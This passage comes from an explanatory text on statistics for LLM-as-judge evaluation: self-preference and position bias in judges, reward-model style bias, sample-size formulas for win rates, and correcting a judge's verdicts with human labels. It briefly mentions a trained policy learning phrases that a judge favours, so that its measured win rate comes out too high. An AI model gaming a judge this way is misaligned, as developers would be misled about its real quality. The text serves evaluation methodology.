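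An average lift of 6.7 points is larger than the difference between a 50% and a 55% win rate, and collecting more comparisons from the same judge won't reduce the lift. Awuni and colleagues tested only open models from 2024, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favour other models in their own families, so the effect isn't limited to open models.

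A panel of judges from several families helps only if its make-up is balanced. When a judge on the panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, the result differed from a balanced panel's in 18.5% of comparisons. Awuni and colleagues recommend reporting how the result changes with the panel, and how often verdicts change when the answers swap places. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability $p$ in either order, its verdict changes with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. Gemma mostly picked the answer it saw first, and its verdicts changed in 79% of pairs, too often for random error to be the whole explanation.

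Reward models have biases too. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including some of the best available, in *One Bias After Another* and found that they reward or penalise answers for resembling a particular model's style. Simple corrections reduced biases towards length and confidence but did not fix this one. The paper also cites a finding that reward models rank answers from their own base model slightly higher. A developer who uses a reward model as the outside judge should therefore check which model it was built on.

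### How many comparisons does it take?

Small improvements take many ratings to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate $w$ from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{w(1-w)}}{w - 0.5}\right)^2$$

comparisons with a clear winner. For a win rate of 55%, this is about 780. For 60% it is about 190, and for 52% it is about 4,900. If raters declare a tie in a fifth of cases, 780 decided comparisons require about 980 prompts.

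Many of the tests in earlier sections are smaller than this. An experiment with the 80 questions of Vicuna-Bench can reliably detect only a win rate of about 65% or more. The 805 instructions of AlpacaEval are enough to detect a win rate of 55%, if the judge is unbiased.

Three ratings of the same pair of answers give less information than one rating each of three different pairs, because they share the same prompt and answers. Extra ratings of a pair are mainly useful for measuring how much people disagree. The calculation also covers only the two models compared. If the developer retrained both with new random seeds, the result might change by several points, as it did for Kim and colleagues. Training three models per arm and dividing the 780 comparisons among them is better than using all 780 on a single pair of models.

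Comparing the self-refined arm with each of the other three takes about 2,340 decided comparisons. At a dollar or more each, these are affordable for a large laboratory but not for many research groups, which is why it is appealing to have a model judge most of the comparisons and people judge a small share.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Suppose a judge compares the self-refined model with the baseline on 10,000 prompts and gives it a win rate of 60%. The standard error is only 0.5 points, but this figure takes no account of the judge's bias. The developer then draws 500 further prompts at random and has both people and the judge compare the answers. The judge again gives 60%, while people give 54%. The corrected win rate is

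$$\hat w = \bar J_{10{,}000} + \big(\bar H_{500} - \bar J_{500}\big) = 60\% + (54\% - 60\%) = 54\%.$$

Here $\bar J$ is the judge's win rate, $\bar H$ is the human one, and the subscripts show the number of comparisons. If the judge and people disagree on a share $d$ of the comparisons, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10{,}000} + \frac{d - 0.06^2}{500}}.$$

The second fraction is much larger than the first, so more verdicts from the judge would hardly help. How often the judge agrees with people matters more. The 500 human labels alone would also give 54%, with a standard error of 2.2 points.

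| Agreement between judge and people | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, best weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 80% | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 90% | 1.5 points | 1.4 points |

When the judge agrees with people 70% of the time, the corrected estimate is less precise than one that ignores the judge, because the correction adds more noise than the extra 10,000 verdicts remove. The two estimates are equally precise at about 76% agreement. The estimates in the last column avoid this problem because they give the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less reliable. With the best weight, the 500 labels are as informative as about 590 labels if the judge agrees with people 70% of the time, and about 1,290 if it agrees 90% of the time. A result of 54% would be clearly above an even split only with the more reliable judge.

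Another approach estimates the judge's error rates. Let $t$ be the probability that the judge picks the new model's answer when people prefer it, and $f$ the probability that the judge picks it when they don't. The judge's win rate is then $tw + f(1-w)$, which gives

$$w = \frac{\bar J - f}{t - f}.$$

For the judge with 70% agreement, $t$ is about 78% and $f$ is about 39%, and the formula again gives 54%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes these two rates in its estimate and can let them vary between groups of outputs, which is useful if a judge is reliable on style but not on facts.

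With either approach, the human labels must be for outputs from the same two models, on the same kind of prompt, as in the main test. Error rates measured on an old benchmark, or before training, may no longer hold. If the policy has learned to use phrases that the judge favours, $f$ will have risen, and correcting with the old value will leave the win rate too high.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many human labels a judge can save. If the judge is no more accurate at marking answers than the model under test is at giving them, no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels by more than half. For example, if a model answers 80% of questions correctly and the judge marks 80% of its answers correctly, the judge saves about 38% of the labels in the most favourable case, where it never accepts a wrong answer.
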